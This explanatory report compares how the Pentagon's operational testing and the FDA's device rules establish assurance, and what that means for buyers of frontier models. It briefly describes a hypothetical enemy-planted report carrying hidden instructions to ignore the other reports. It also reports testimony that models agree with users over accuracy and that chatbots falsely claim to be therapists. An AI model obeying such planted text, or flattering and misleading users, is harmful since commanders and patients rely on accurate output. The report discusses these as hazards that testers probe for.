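# AI assurance in defense acquisition and medical device regulation, and what buyers of frontier models inherit

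## What assurance means and who demands it

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will work as claimed in a stated setting. Engineers seek it for aircraft, weapons and medical equipment, where a failure can kill someone and a buyer cannot judge the product by looking at it. Two US institutions have long experience deciding whether complex products deserve that confidence. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) tests the military systems it buys. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell.

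Military and medical buyers can now also buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models for many tasks their developers never specified, which makes them an awkward fit for institutions used to products with a stated purpose.

Suppose a military staff buys access to a frontier model to summarize intelligence reports, and a hospital buys access to the same model to draft discharge instructions, which tell patients what medicines to take at home and when to come back. An error might hide the one intelligence report that contradicts the others, or double a patient's dose. Each buyer builds an application around the model by adding instructions, data, software, and a person assigned to check the output.

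### Assurance and the words around it

*The AI Assurance Landscape*, by Stanley, Ferguson and Korman, identifies more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance, which have no common vocabulary. The hospital's case helps distinguish the main terms.

Testing means running the system and recording what happens. The hospital might give the model several hundred old patient records and read the drafts that come back. Verification compares the results with a specification. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiology products, describes it as confirming that the builders did the job correctly and met the specified requirements. If the hospital specified that every draft must list every prescribed medicine and fit on two pages, verification checks that each draft does both. Validation checks whether the drafts serve their purpose, which here means whether patients who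 read them take the right pills. A draft can pass verification and fail validation, for instance if the specification set no reading level and patients can't understand the draft.

Certification is a formal statement, by a body authorized to make it, that a product meets a set standard. Compliance means that an organization has met the rules that apply to it, even if those rules have little to do with whether the product works. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, gives the example of Section 508, the US rule on making federal technology accessible to people with disabilities. The paper leaves it to other tools and processes.

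Definitions of validation vary. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts a definition of validation as checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which many engineers call verification. It also cites a 1995 Pentagon definition, written for simulations, in which validation measures how accurately a model represents its subject. When a supplier says it has "validated" a model, the buyer therefore learns very little until the supplier explains what it compared the model with.

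Testing provides evidence for assurance but is seldom enough on its own. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is the FDA's guidance on the software that device makers use in their factories and quality records. It repeats an old warning that testing alone is often insufficient to establish that software is fit for its intended use. Similarly, the think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of a military AI system may not track its performance in operation. A model could score well on a public summarizing test and still leave out the report that the staff's commander most needed.

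Sources also disagree about whether assurance is a process or the grounds for confidence in a system. Robbins and colleagues define it as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk. Batarseh and colleagues also call it a process, one that ensures outcomes are valid, ethical, unbiased, fair and "explainable to a layman". It is hard to think of a frontier model that would satisfy that whole list. If assurance is a process, an organization can complete every step and still have poor grounds for confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining the process separately and defining assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system used within its scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks.

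### Claims, evidence and context

Five of the Kapusta framework's seven authors came from the Pentagon's AI office, and they wrote it around military approvals and terms. People often associate the framework with MITRE, where its lead author works, and it borrows from the MITRE white paper.

The framework centres on the assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The idea is older than the current interest in AI. The International Organization for Standardization treats claims supported by argument and evidence as the essential concept of its software assurance standards (ISO, 2019), and lists context, evidence, claim and inference among the parts of a case (ISO, 2022).

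In the hospital, one claim might be that drafts include every medicine on the patient's discharge list. The evidence is the application's results on old records. The context is adult patients, instructions in English, and a nurse who reads each draft before the patient gets it. The inference is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why results on last year's records should hold for next month's patients. If a children's ward starts using the application, or the nurse stops reading the drafts, the same evidence no longer supports the claim.

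In an example from the FDA's guidance, software reorders materials for a production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. The manufacturer does not rate a software failure as high risk, because the person should catch any mix-up. If the software also does the checking, the same failure becomes high risk and calls for more assurance work.

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases:

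- **Prepare.** The developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They write down the claims, decide what evidence would support them and who will review it, and draw up a plan.
- **Establish.** The developers assess the system, fix what they find and assess it again. Assessment here includes audits, surveys, inspections and simulations as well as tests. The phase ends when the relevant stakeholders accept the case for the top-level claim, which is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes within its scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life.
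- **Maintain.** The operators monitor the system, control its versions, deal with incidents, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

The maintain phase matters more than its place at the end suggests, because on this account assurance depends on the system staying within its scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable. Pomales (2025) argues similarly in a Pentagon briefing, *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness*, that testing should shift from a single event to a process that starts early in a system's life and produces evidence about risk.

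The MITRE white paper gives the most detailed example of assurance in practice. Robbins and colleagues applied their process, which is closely related to the Kapusta framework, to a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. They worried most that the robot might identify the wrong patient or get lost. They redesigned the software so that it would take several unlikely failures at once to misidentify a patient, and they added a separate indoor positioning system to check the robot's location. On a second pass they listed 58 risks, tested the robot in simulation and with human participants, and judged the risks adequately controlled.

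That is decent evidence for preparing and establishing assurance but not for maintaining it, because the team wrote plans for change control and monitoring but did not carry them out in the pilot. The team could also redesign the robot, which a hospital cannot do with somebody else's frontier model.

The Kapusta framework sets no pass marks and assigns no roles, and Kapusta and colleagues concede that practical use will need more detail. The latest edition of ISO's assurance vocabulary (ISO, 2025) leaves out the assurance of services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and a model running on its supplier's computers is such a service. Robbins and colleagues warn that people may understand the general risks of a general-purpose model well and still not know its risks for a specific mission.

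### A buyer that tests and a regulator that licenses

The U.S. Department of Defense is both customer and tester. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets policy for operational test and evaluation, in which independent testers try a system with typical users under realistic conditions. The policy covers services as well as systems. For AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has testers withhold test data from the developer and gives testers access to the developer's own data and trained models. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI.

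The results reach people who can act on them. In early 2024, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) completed a report on the F-35 fighter, a program worth $2 trillion. The report informed the decision on full-rate production but did not determine it. Still, a customer who might order fewer aircraft has strong leverage over the company that builds them.

For medical devices, the FDA demands the evidence and hospitals buy the product. A company that wants to sell a device that legally requires marketing authorization must submit evidence to the FDA, which grants or refuses permission. Hospitals that later buy the device can rely on that decision without seeing most of the evidence behind it. They also benefit from the FDA's power to keep a product off the market, which no single hospital has. The FDA has stated that its oversight applies to generative AI products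 that meet the legal definition of a device, so a model offered for general writing and analysis will usually reach the hospital without an FDA decision.

So the buyer of a frontier model usually has neither the Pentagon's testers nor a regulator's prior judgment. Even large public buyers struggle. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies and draws on interviews with officials at five. Officials at all five reported trouble finding technical experts, defining requirements, and choosing ways to test. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how often AI purchases fail across government. But if the Departments of Defense and Veterans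 Affairs lack the experts, a single hospital will probably struggle more.

The military staff in the example is better placed than the hospital because it belongs to an organization with professional testers. But those testers may not have the time, methods or access they need to examine a general-purpose chatbot.

### How buyers get a frontier model

Training a frontier model on a very large body of text and other data produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Buyers rarely receive the weights. Usually the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the computers of the supplier (the company that develops and offers it) or of a cloud company, and the buyer sends text over a network and gets text back. This arrangement fits the description of software as a service in the FDA's guidance, in which the customer does not control the underlying machines or the application's individual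 capabilities, apart from a few settings.

Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, which officials often preferred because AI needs continuing assessment and support. Some buyers deal directly with the supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million, under an authority that is generally exempt from federal procurement rules. Other buyers go through the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the whole government. It announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, and it runs a platform where agencies can use several companies' models.

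A model can also come as part of another product. The same agency bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot that the vendor offered with it, although the agency had stated no requirement for one. When a buyer gets a model this way or through a reseller, its contract may be with a company that did not develop the model and knows little about how it works.

The remaining option, if the supplier permits it, is for the buyer to install the weights on its own machines. The buyer then decides when the version changes and can run the same test on the same model a year later, but it needs the hardware and staff to run the model. Having the weights also doesn't give the buyer information about the training data.

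### Three senses of inheriting

People who say that buyers of frontier models could inherit the requirements of defense acquisition or device regulation may mean that the law binds the buyer, that the buyer can copy a requirement into a contract, or that the buyer can rely on evidence produced for another purpose.

A buyer's legal duties depend on who it is and what it does. FDA regulations require device manufacturers to validate the software they use in production, though the agency's guidance on how to do so is only a recommendation. A hospital that only uses a product is not a manufacturer and does not have that duty. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office generally requires federal agencies to include terms on data and intellectual property in their AI contracts. Private hospitals may borrow from the memorandum but don't have to follow it.

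A buyer who borrows has to negotiate, and the result depends on what the supplier will agree to. The hospital might ask for notice before the model changes, or for the right to publish its own test results. Buyers who skip this step can regret it. GAO reports that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get generative AI for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, started without well-defined requirements and could not hold vendors to account for what they delivered. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

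Relying on other people's evidence is cheaper, and the FDA accepts it within limits. The agency acknowledges in its guidance that a device manufacturer may have little access to a software vendor's information and may be unable to audit the vendor on site. The manufacturer can instead review certifications and the vendor's own validation work, and decide what more it needs. If it uses an ordinary spreadsheet to record oven temperatures, the vendor's work and a correct installation may be enough. If it adds a formula that uses those temperatures to determine whether the process is under control, it may have to validate the formula itself.

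A frontier model drafting discharge instructions is closer to the formula. The supplier's published results might show that the model reads long documents accurately, but the hospital has to run its own test to learn how often the model omits a medicine when using the hospital's records and instructions.

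## Intended use and the FDA's routes to market

A company that wants to sell medical software in the United States has to state what the software is for, which patients it serves and who will operate it. The FDA calls this the intended use, and it determines whether the software counts as a medical device, how much risk the agency assigns to it, and what evidence the company must submit. The FDA can regulate two products with identical code differently if their makers offer them for different purposes.

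FDA regulations define a product's intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labeling. The agency can infer that intent from advertisements, sales talk and the product's design, so the maker's own statement of intended use isn't decisive.

### When software is a device

Federal law defines a device largely by purpose. The definition covers products for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, which taken literally would include a lot of ordinary hospital software. Congress narrowed it in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA lists five kinds of excluded software in its webinar slides: administrative tools, healthy-lifestyle tools, electronic patient records, tools that transfer, store or display data, and some clinical decision support.

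Clinical decision support is the exclusion that matters most for a model that reads patient records. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since January 29, 2026, explains the four conditions in the statute. Software escapes the device definition under this exclusion only if it meets all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
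- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as lab results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

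In the FDA's examples, a small change in what a program does can change how the agency regulates it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, it is a device, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the reasoning. The agency also does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary, but a program that reads the X-ray itself is a device.

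Both of the tolerated programs depend on the FDA's forbearance. The agency thinks software that gives a single specific answer does not quite fit the statute, but says it will not enforce the rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. This policy dates from January 6, 2026, when the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance. It made a small correction later that month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports complaints that the 2022 guidance imposed limits with no basis in the statute. The critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. As Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA did not seek public comment on the new guidance, which is unusual for changes of that size, and it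 could tighten the policy just as easily.

A frontier model may have particular trouble meeting the requirement that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on, and what the clinical studies found. The agency wants adequate background even when the software is proprietary. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA counts the program as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the suggestion.

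A hospital using a hosted model usually knows less than that about how the model produces its answers. The hospital has a better case if its application links every suggestion to a line in the patient's record or to a published guideline, because the nurse can then check the suggestion without knowing anything about the model.

### Risk classes and the three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, carry low risk and must meet only general controls, which include registration and accurate labeling. Most need no FDA review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as those that keep a patient alive, and new types of device that the FDA has not yet classified. Classification regulations describe device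 types mostly by what they are for, so a device's intended use helps determine its class, and the class usually determines its route to market.

Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The FDA first checks whether the two have the same intended use. The comparison fails if they don't; otherwise the agency goes on to compare the technology. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety or effectiveness question, and that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence is mostly laboratory tests, software documentation and performance data, often without a new clinical trial.

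The predicate can be decades old. The FDA's standard clearance letter, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, refers to predicates on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress enacted the modern device law, and limits the finding to the uses listed in its enclosure. A hospital can conclude from a clearance that a device is about as good as an older one for a particular use, which may be less than "cleared" suggests to a purchasing department.

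Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo classification.

De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. Without it, such a device would fall into class III by default. The company has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use, which often requires clinical data. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type and writes any special controls for it, and later companies can use the device as a predicate. The two De Novo decisions in Innolitics's count created categories for neurological classification and for assessing burn wounds. According to AI Health Global's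 *FDA-Cleared AI Health Tools*, Viz.ai obtained a De Novo decision in 2018 for software that flags suspected strokes. It has since received more than fifty 510(k) clearances.

Special controls can be demanding. At a 2025 meeting of FDA advisers, Pamela Scott of the FDA said those for existing digital therapies without AI include software validation, hazard analysis, labeling and well-controlled clinical trials.

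Premarket approval, the route for most class III devices, has the strictest requirements. The company must provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective for its stated use. Equivalence to another product isn't enough. The FDA also reviews how the company makes the device. None of the AI devices in Innolitics's count came through premarket approval, and most authorized AI devices have much less evidence behind them. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials.

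### Which language-model devices have got through

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, wrote that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

That is difficult to reconcile with a product called UpDoc. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared the product. The maker calls it the first software device to use patient-facing large language models. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database confirms the clearance, showing that the agency received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the device on December 23 under the classification "Calculator, Drug Dose."

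UpDoc, whose predicate was an earlier product called the d-Nav System, helps patients follow an insulin plan. In its decision summary, the FDA says that a health care provider sets each patient's plan, including the instructions for adjusting insulin. The product has a conversation service, which the company calls an agent, and a separate clinical service. *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, interprets the summary to mean that the conversation service records blood sugar, meals and symptoms, while the clinical service carries out dosing rules that a physician has defined. On that reading, the language model in the conversation service does not choose the dose.

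The spokesperson may have been counting UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational front end, which would fit its classification. The company got a language model into a cleared product by giving the product a narrow job and finding an older device that did the same job. The FDA clearance letter also covers a plan for certain later changes without a new application, but a major change in intended use still requires one. The model inside UpDoc could presumably discuss depression as fluently as insulin, but the clearance would not cover a version of the product that treated depression.

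Other cleared products use foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A foundation model need not generate text. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports a 510(k) clearance for software that detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. AI Health Global reports another 510(k) clearance, for a foundation model product from the company Aidoc. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* dates that clearance to 2026 and describes the product as triage software, which moves urgent cases up the queue. These secondary sources have less authority than an FDA record. The clearances are compatible with the spokesperson's statement if the products only flag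 findings and don't write prose.

As of early December 2026, the record includes one cleared product that, according to its maker, uses large language models, and at least two that use foundation models to read images. The FDA cleared all of them through 510(k).

Companies use the FDA's name to advertise several products that the agency has not authorized. The FDA has given a handful of generative AI tools, some of which draft radiology reports from chest X-rays, "breakthrough" designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and prioritized review. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports another, in November. A company with this designation still has to submit its evidence and may not win authorization. MedTech Dive also describes an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant,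 Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### What the FDA has asked about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss how to oversee generative AI devices from design through use. In its briefing paper, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate the generative AI products within its jurisdiction, and it set no policy.

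The committee's meeting on November 6, 2025, was about mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The FDA then asked the committee about one imaginary product, a therapy program built on a large language model, and kept changing its purpose:

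- As a prescription treatment for adults with major depression who are not in therapy, the committee wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list. It also wanted evidence on daily functioning, a count of missed safety events, and clinician oversight at the start.
- As an over-the-counter product for people who already have a diagnosis, the committee would consider it only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use.
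- As an over-the-counter product that diagnoses and treats depression by itself, it would need close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive data from randomized trials. Members thought current AI could not reliably do parts of this job, such as detecting suicidal intent.
- As a product that diagnoses and treats several conditions, it would carry the highest risk of all the versions for adults.
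- For children and adolescents, even on prescription, it would need large pediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight.

The committee's demands rose across these versions because the product was for different people and involved fewer clinicians, even though the technology did not need to change.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the proposed way of judging risk. One scale measures what the software does, from offering information, through directing a person's action and acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. The harder a mistake is to catch and the more damage it can do, the more evidence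 the FDA would want.

The paper borrows its approach to evidence from the way doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behavior. The company would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real patient inputs or having clinicians judge its answers. Lenz thinks this is mostly verification and validation under new names. She also identifies a more basic gap. The pass marks come from the design requirements, and the FDA does not discuss how a company should write those for a product whose outputs vary.

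The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) warns that formal guidance could be several steps away and that policy may emerge from individual decisions in the meantime. If so, companies will probably study UpDoc's file closely.

### The military version of a stated use

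The Pentagon does not classify or clear products as the FDA does, and its nearest equivalent to an intended use is a written requirement. Military users describe the mission, the capability they lack and the performance they need, often with both a minimum value and a preferred one. They also describe the operational context, which covers who will use the system, where, how often, and what an enemy might do to it. Operational testers take their measures from these documents.

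For the intelligence staff, a usable requirement might be that the application condenses the night's reports into two pages by 6 a.m., keeps every report that bears on the commander's listed priorities, and marks reports that contradict each other. The context might be analysts with a year's experience working on a classified network. An application can fail that requirement, but it is hard to see how one could fail a requirement to "help analysts work faster." Officials on the Maven program learned what happens when requirements are that loose.

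The FDA holds a device's seller to the purpose the seller states. In the military, the buyer states the purpose, so staff can add a new use without a regulator's permission. However, the buyer might never state a purpose for an informal purchase.

### Whether a general-purpose model can meet the requirement

Both systems suggest an argument about frontier models:

1. Nobody can show that a product is effective except for a stated use.
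2. A general-purpose model has no single stated use.
3. Therefore the requirement to show effectiveness attaches to the application and not to the model.

The opening premise is close to the text of the law, which requires the FDA to judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the people it is meant to serve, under the conditions in its labeling, by weighing probable benefit against probable risk. The premise also makes sense outside the law, since a model that leaves out one detail in 50 might be excellent for summarizing meetings but dangerous for listing a patient's medicines.

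The premise about general-purpose models is true of how suppliers sell them today. MedTech Dive reports the FDA's concern that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. An earlier MedTech Dive article reports that open-ended inputs and multiple tasks make the limits of intended use harder to know. But a supplier could still list 20 medical uses and produce evidence for each. Suppliers have commercial reasons not to, since each claim could make the model a device subject to the FDA's requirements.

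The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the application has a definite use. An application that drafts discharge instructions has one, but a chat window that the hospital opens to all its staff for "clinical and administrative support" does not, even if it carries the hospital's logo.

The FDA's current thinking is consistent with the conclusion. RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices* reports that the agency would evaluate the final device that users see, not the foundation model alone. But three objections need answers, and two of them change the argument.

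It is partly right that a supplier's marketing and its customers' foreseeable behavior can reveal a use the supplier never stated. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that labeling, claims or functionality can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight. A supplier that advertises its model as a treatment for depression can't avoid that oversight with a disclaimer in small print. Speakers at the 2025 meeting wanted the FDA to go further. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study chatbots, said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and the head of a patients' group asked the agency to regulate AI companions as devices.

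But under FDA regulations, a company's knowledge that customers use its product for some other purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use. Doctors often use devices for purposes the maker never claimed. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's purview, even though many people ask them about their health. Even if the agency did infer ten intended uses from a supplier's behavior, someone would still have to show that the product was effective for each. The objection does show that some suppliers are responsible for particular uses, but it does not refute the argument.

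**Some hazards can be tested for without knowing the intended use.** A tester can check whether a model invents facts, gives instructions for self-harm, or abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the 2025 meeting that models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and that they express high confidence when answering impossible questions. These faults could matter as much to intelligence staff as to a hospital.

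This objection holds only for hazards, while the argument is about effectiveness. A model can pass every hazard test and still write discharge instructions that nobody understands. The buyer also has to decide how much of a hazard to tolerate, which depends on the use. A model's habit of agreeing with the user is much worse when it provides therapy than when it reformats medicine lists. Suppliers should still test for general hazards and show buyers the results.

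**A regulator might review a model once and let many companies reuse the review.** The FDA is discussing a version of this idea. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes voluntary "master files" in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model without becoming responsible for any particular device. A company that built a device on the model could cite the file in its application, even if it had never seen the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a gel capsule maker, who can tell the FDA the ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses the capsule.

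Master files could save a lot of repeated work, and they might give the FDA information that no single hospital could get from a large AI company. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorize the model for any device use, and that each device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The capsule comparison is also imperfect, because a capsule does much the same thing whatever drug is in it, while a model's behavior depends heavily on the instructions and data that the application supplies. A hospital whose tool is not a device would get no direct benefit, because it would have no FDA submission to attach the file to.

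The conclusion should therefore be narrower. Evidence of effectiveness is specific to an application, but evidence about general hazards and how the supplier built the model can apply to the model itself. Buyers can share this model-level evidence as long as they use the version it describes.

### What the hospital writes down

The hospital's tool may or may not count as a device. The FDA's guidance describes a similar program that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers. The agency does not consider that program a device, provided the professional can review the basis for its suggestions. The table applies the guidance to several ways the hospital might state the tool's purpose. The FDA has not ruled on these wordings.

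| Stated purpose | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers medicines, care instructions and appointments from the record into a draft for a nurse to check and edit | Not a device | Close to the FDA's example, if the nurse can trace each item to the record |
| Suggests follow-up tests for a doctor to consider, with the guideline behind each one | Not a device | Gives a professional options and a way to check them |
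| Suggests follow-up tests for a doctor to consider, without reasons | Device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Warns a nurse that a patient may develop sepsis | Device | Detects a life-threatening condition and supports an urgent decision |
| Reads the patient's last X-ray and adds the findings to the draft | Device | Analyzes a medical image |
| Tells patients at home whether to change a dose | Device | Gives treatment recommendations to patients |

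The first wording depends on the nurse's review. If the hospital designs the software to send each draft automatically unless a nurse objects within a minute, the FDA could reasonably doubt that this review is part of the software's purpose. The agency's guidance says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, increases when people have little time.

The hospital can also combine several functions in one product. If it added a dosing chat for patients, the chat would be a device, and the FDA would assess it within the combined product. The record-gathering function would still not be a device.

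Under the FDA's policy on device software, the manufacturer is whoever creates the software's specifications, designs it, labels it, or assembles it from other companies' components. If a vendor sells the hospital a finished discharge application, the vendor is the manufacturer. If the hospital connects a general-purpose model to its own records, writes the instructions and decides that patients will get dosing advice, the hospital is most likely the manufacturer. The model's supplier is then closer to a parts supplier, unless it has advertised the model for that use.

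An exemption covers licensed practitioners who make software solely for their own practice and do not promote it to others, including a doctor who shares a program with colleagues in the same practice. It is less clear whether the exemption extends to a large hospital's software department, so a hospital that plans to rely on it should ask the FDA before building anything.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health technology company Verily, told the 2025 meeting that the organizations that deploy AI usually carry the liability now. The providers have a good case when they buy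 a finished medical product, but a weaker one when a hospital has given a general-purpose model a medical purpose of its own, since the supplier may not know that the discharge tool exists.

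## Independent testing and the data it needs

A written purpose gives testers something to measure. The Pentagon does its measuring through developmental and operational testing.

In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical specifications while they are still building it, and fix the faults they find. Operational testing comes later, when the system is nearly finished and typical users try it in realistic conditions. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

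Developmental testers might give the intelligence staff's summarizing application a few hundred archived reports and count how many it leaves out. Operational testers would have analysts use it overnight on the classified network, with a 6 a.m. deadline, some contradictory reports, and a colleague playing an enemy and planting false ones. The application could leave out nothing in the first test and still fail the second, for instance if the analysts trusted its summaries so much that they stopped opening the original reports.

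The U.S. Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing requires testers to use a version of the system representative of the one that units will get, with trained operators. Where relevant, those operators include the people who defend the network, such as a cloud company's security staff. The instruction also encourages realistic testing early in a program, when a redesign is still affordable.

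Operational testers can judge a system on four criteria. A system is effective if a unit can accomplish its mission with it. It is suitable if the unit can keep using it in the field, which depends on reliability, training, maintenance and safety. It is survivable if it can avoid or withstand attack, including cyberattack, and lethal if it does enough damage to its target.

Lethality doesn't apply to the summarizing application, but the other verdicts do, and the application can pass on one and fail on another. It might produce excellent summaries but be down two nights a week, which would make it effective but unsuitable. It might also fail on survivability, working perfectly until an enemy plants a report with hidden instructions to ignore all the others. A tester who used only reports from friendly sources would not find that failure.

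### The test office and the 2025 cuts

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. Test agencies inside the military services plan and run most tests. The director decides which systems need central oversight, approves the test plans for those systems, and reports independently on the results. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering similarly oversees developmental testing.

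The testers are therefore independent only of the company that built the system and the program manager who needs it to succeed. They still work for the military, but this limited independence is usually enough for them to put bad results in writing.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply, to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth argued that the office's redundant work beyond its legal duties slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

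Counts of the earlier workforce differ. The Washington Times (2025) reports 94 employees, 82 of them civilians. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions, some of which were presumably vacant. By either count, the office lost more than half its civilians.

Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* conceded that cuts to the Defense Department's testing office could speed fielding but warned about the loss of independent oversight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provided better evidence a year later. It reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors that they had received more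 programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

These views come from staff whose office had just lost most of its people, so they aren't neutral. But 30 civilians for 173 programs is nearly six programs per person, and some of the 30 do administrative work.

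Many fast-moving programs fall outside central oversight. Military Times reports that, as of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The oversight office seems too stretched to give much attention to a chatbot that summarizes documents.

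### Four datasets, one of them secret

DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon issued in December 2024, adapts operational testing to AI. In it, the U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
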